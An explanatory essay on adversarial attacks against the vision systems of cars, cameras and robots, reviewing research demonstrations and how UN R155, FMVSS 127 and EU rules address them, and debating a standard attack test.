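Defences remain incomplete, but there is no well-known case of a criminal attacking the segmentation network of a car, camera or robot in use. The closest reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or might have caused harm, describe research. In *Incident 159*, Tencent Keen Security Lab attacked Tesla's Autopilot with computed patterns and also took control of it with a wireless gamepad. Tesla questioned whether this was practical in the real world, and the database's editors later downgraded the entry from an incident to an issue.

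Another report in the AI Incident Database describes lidar interference that hid moving pedestrians from vehicles in simulation. The report calls a motive for such an attack hard to imagine. Hackread's *'Optical Adversarial Attack' uses low-cost projector to trick AI* (2021) covers another demonstration.

### Demonstrations on cars that people can buy

Researchers have fooled commercial products, mostly with traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The team didn't have the car's neural network but reported that its printed signs consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions.

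The security company McAfee altered a speed limit sign so that a Mobileye camera misread it. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla, which used the camera, acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Mobileye replied that even a human would read the sign as 85 instead of 35, and that it does not consider tricking the camera an attack.

The broadest test suggests such successes are hard to repeat. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four recent car models at 5 mph towards stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on the roof of a car park. They used three published methods and two public detectors to compute adversarial patterns, then stuck printed copies on the signs. Three of the cars recognised only one of the two kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations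 of pattern, sign and car.

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, both against the stop-sign recognition of the same car, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods. One method had fooled a commercial car in its own paper but failed against all four cars here.

The team tested each combination just three times, and by the calculation used earlier for the model vehicles, three failures in a row rule out only success rates above 63%. Its estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is generous. The team counted every car sold by five brands, although it tested one model each from four of them.

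Wang and colleagues think that part of the explanation is that cars store the signs they detect. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory, so they need to detect a sign only once. If such a car has ten chances to detect a sign, and an attack hides the sign each time with an independent probability of 90%, the chance that the car never detects it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Some attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% by older measures had success rates of 6.6% or less once the team took this memory into account, even when the attacker knew the model. The same memory helps an attacker who wants to make a car detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough.

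A memory of this kind would offer less protection for pedestrians than for signs, because signs stay in place while a pedestrian may step into the road. The tests also involved no label map, so their success rates don't carry over to segmentation.

### Cones and stolen passwords

People who want to disrupt a machine have easier methods than computing an adversarial pattern. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no knowledge of the cars' neural networks.

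In March 2021, hackers gained access to video from about 150,000 cameras run through the company Verkada. This is close to the access an attacker would need to add noise to the video or replay old footage. As far as is known, the hackers watched the video but did not alter it.

### What the lack of reports means

The lack of reported attacks is some evidence that attacks are uncommon, because a poster that made passing cars brake would affect many drivers, and drivers do report needless braking.

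However, a complaint rarely identifies the cause. An investigator would need the recorded images, and probably the network as well, to recognise an attack. A single attack that hid one pedestrian could look like an ordinary software failure. Nobody knows how many people have tried such attacks. If nobody has, the absence of reports is not evidence that a car would withstand one.

### What Regulation 155 asks of carmakers

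UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to act even if no attack has been recorded. To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its security management, valid for at most three years. It must assess the risks to the vehicle, protect against them and test the protection. At least once a year, it must also report to the approval authority what its monitoring has found, including new attacks. The regulation does not require these reports to be published, so an attack could be reported to an authority without becoming public.

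Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every risk assessment must consider. It mentions manipulated sensor input but not adversarial examples. Entry 32.1 includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects and gives the example of a magnet used to tamper with a gearbox sensor. Entry 16.3 covers interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors.

Like a poster, the magnet changes what a sensor measures without touching the software. This weakens the argument that a poster is not a cyber threat, which a manufacturer that shares Mobileye's view might make.

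The table matches four attacks with the entries that seem to fit them best.

| Attack | Closest entry in Annex 5 | Protection listed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added between camera and computer | 32.1, unauthorised hardware that intercepts data | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
| Forged sensor data from another car | 11.2, malicious messages between vehicles | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered |
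| Printed poster | 32.1, manipulated sensor information | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
| Backdoor planted through training data | 27.1, hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | Follow best practice in development |

Access control cannot stop an attack that uses a poster, because the attacker never touches the car. The regulation covers such cases only through a general rule that the manufacturer must provide another protection if a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources to counter attacks on sensors. In a car, this could mean checking the camera against radar or lidar.

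The approval authority tests a sample of the manufacturer's documented measures, focusing on risks that the assessment rated high. It can refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored a listed threat. But if a manufacturer considers posters, rates them as a low risk and gives plausible reasons, the authority may never test the car with one.

Two industry standards leave similar room for judgement, as neither sets a minimum level of resistance to adversarial patterns. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, last updated in May 2026, the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to ISO/SAE 21434. That standard describes how to analyse threats and manage risks over a vehicle's life but does not prescribe particular technologies, so how a manufacturer treats manipulated camera images depends on its own analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on the safety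 of AI in road vehicles, addresses dangerous behaviour caused by errors or inadequate output, so it applies more naturally to pedestrians a network misses by itself than to those an attacker hides.

### The American braking rule

The US rule closest to the 2017 braking scenario is *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR). It requires new cars and light trucks to warn the driver and brake automatically when a collision with a vehicle or pedestrian is imminent. The pedestrian requirement applies between 10 and 73 km/h, and the car must not hit the mannequin in the tests.

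Manufacturers must comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving these dates to 2031 and 2032. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication, and 2029 remains the legal date unless NHTSA adopts it. The headline of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final, and Land Line reported 2031 as the new deadline.

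NHTSA justified the delay by citing preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Carmakers have also gone to court. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the case has been on hold since February 2025. It was still pending when the proposal appeared, according to a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

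The standard does not mention manipulated sensor input, and its test conditions largely exclude it. The sensors must be clean, the weather dry and clear, and nothing may stand within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path except what the test requires, so a tester would have to remove a roadside poster closer than that. The system must warn the driver when an obstruction degrades its performance, but a poster does not obstruct the camera.

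One part of the standard comes closer to an adversarial test. The car drives towards a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, 2.4 by 3.7 metres, and fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration. Like the adversarial manhole cover, the plate is a harmless object in the lane that might set off the brakes. However, it has no pattern computed to resemble an obstacle.

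### EU rules for cameras and robots

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning and against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

Few of the machines discussed so far have to comply with the article soon. It does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, though the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. Remote biometric identification is on the list of high-risk uses, but software that only detects whether somebody is in a shop probably is not. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated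 products.

For robots, the EU Machinery Regulation applies sooner, from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. An attack with a printed patch could count as such an attempt. Wang, Han and colleagues have already used patches against real robots, so a manufacturer would find it harder to call such an attack unforeseeable.

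The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with a data connection, including network cameras, but not type-approved vehicles. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027 and include protecting data and commands against unauthorised manipulation. This should make it harder to add noise to a shop's video or replay old footage, but it offers little protection against a burglar carrying a printed adversarial pattern. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. If authorities treat a weakness to adversarial patterns as a vulnerability, these reports could eventually improve the record of incidents.

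### Should there be a standard attack test?

None of these rules requires a test with an adversarial pattern, so a machine can comply with them and still be vulnerable to published attacks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, puts systematic security validation of AI models first among its challenges and recommendations for autonomous driving.

A test could also reveal differences between cars that buyers can't see. The car-park experiment needed only printed signs and public detectors to find a weakness in one car that the others did not show. An authority could repeat that test at modest cost. At present, each manufacturer largely decides for itself which patterns to test.

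The main argument against a standard test is that most cars would pass it whether or not they were secure. Patterns rarely work on networks they were not made for, as the 28 failed combinations illustrate. A manufacturer could also train its network to resist the official pattern without making it safer against a new one. Officials have had a similar worry about Regulation 155. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) reports that an international workshop concluded that Annex 5 should not become a checklist.

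A strict test could also do harm. Most hardened segmentation networks label clean images less accurately, so a network hardened to pass the test might miss more pedestrians in ordinary traffic. NHTSA expects the braking rule to save at least 360 lives a year, so a small loss of everyday performance could outweigh the benefit of stopping a rare attack.

A better test would use a new pattern for each car, computed with access to its network, and check whether the whole car stops in time. The tester would repeat each run with an ordinary poster of the same size as a control. Certificates could supplement the test by covering faint digital noise. Regulation 155 already lets authorities test together with the manufacturer and receive confidential information, so access to the network need not be an obstacle. The test might be expensive, however, because the tester would have to compute and print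 a new pattern whenever a software update changed the network.
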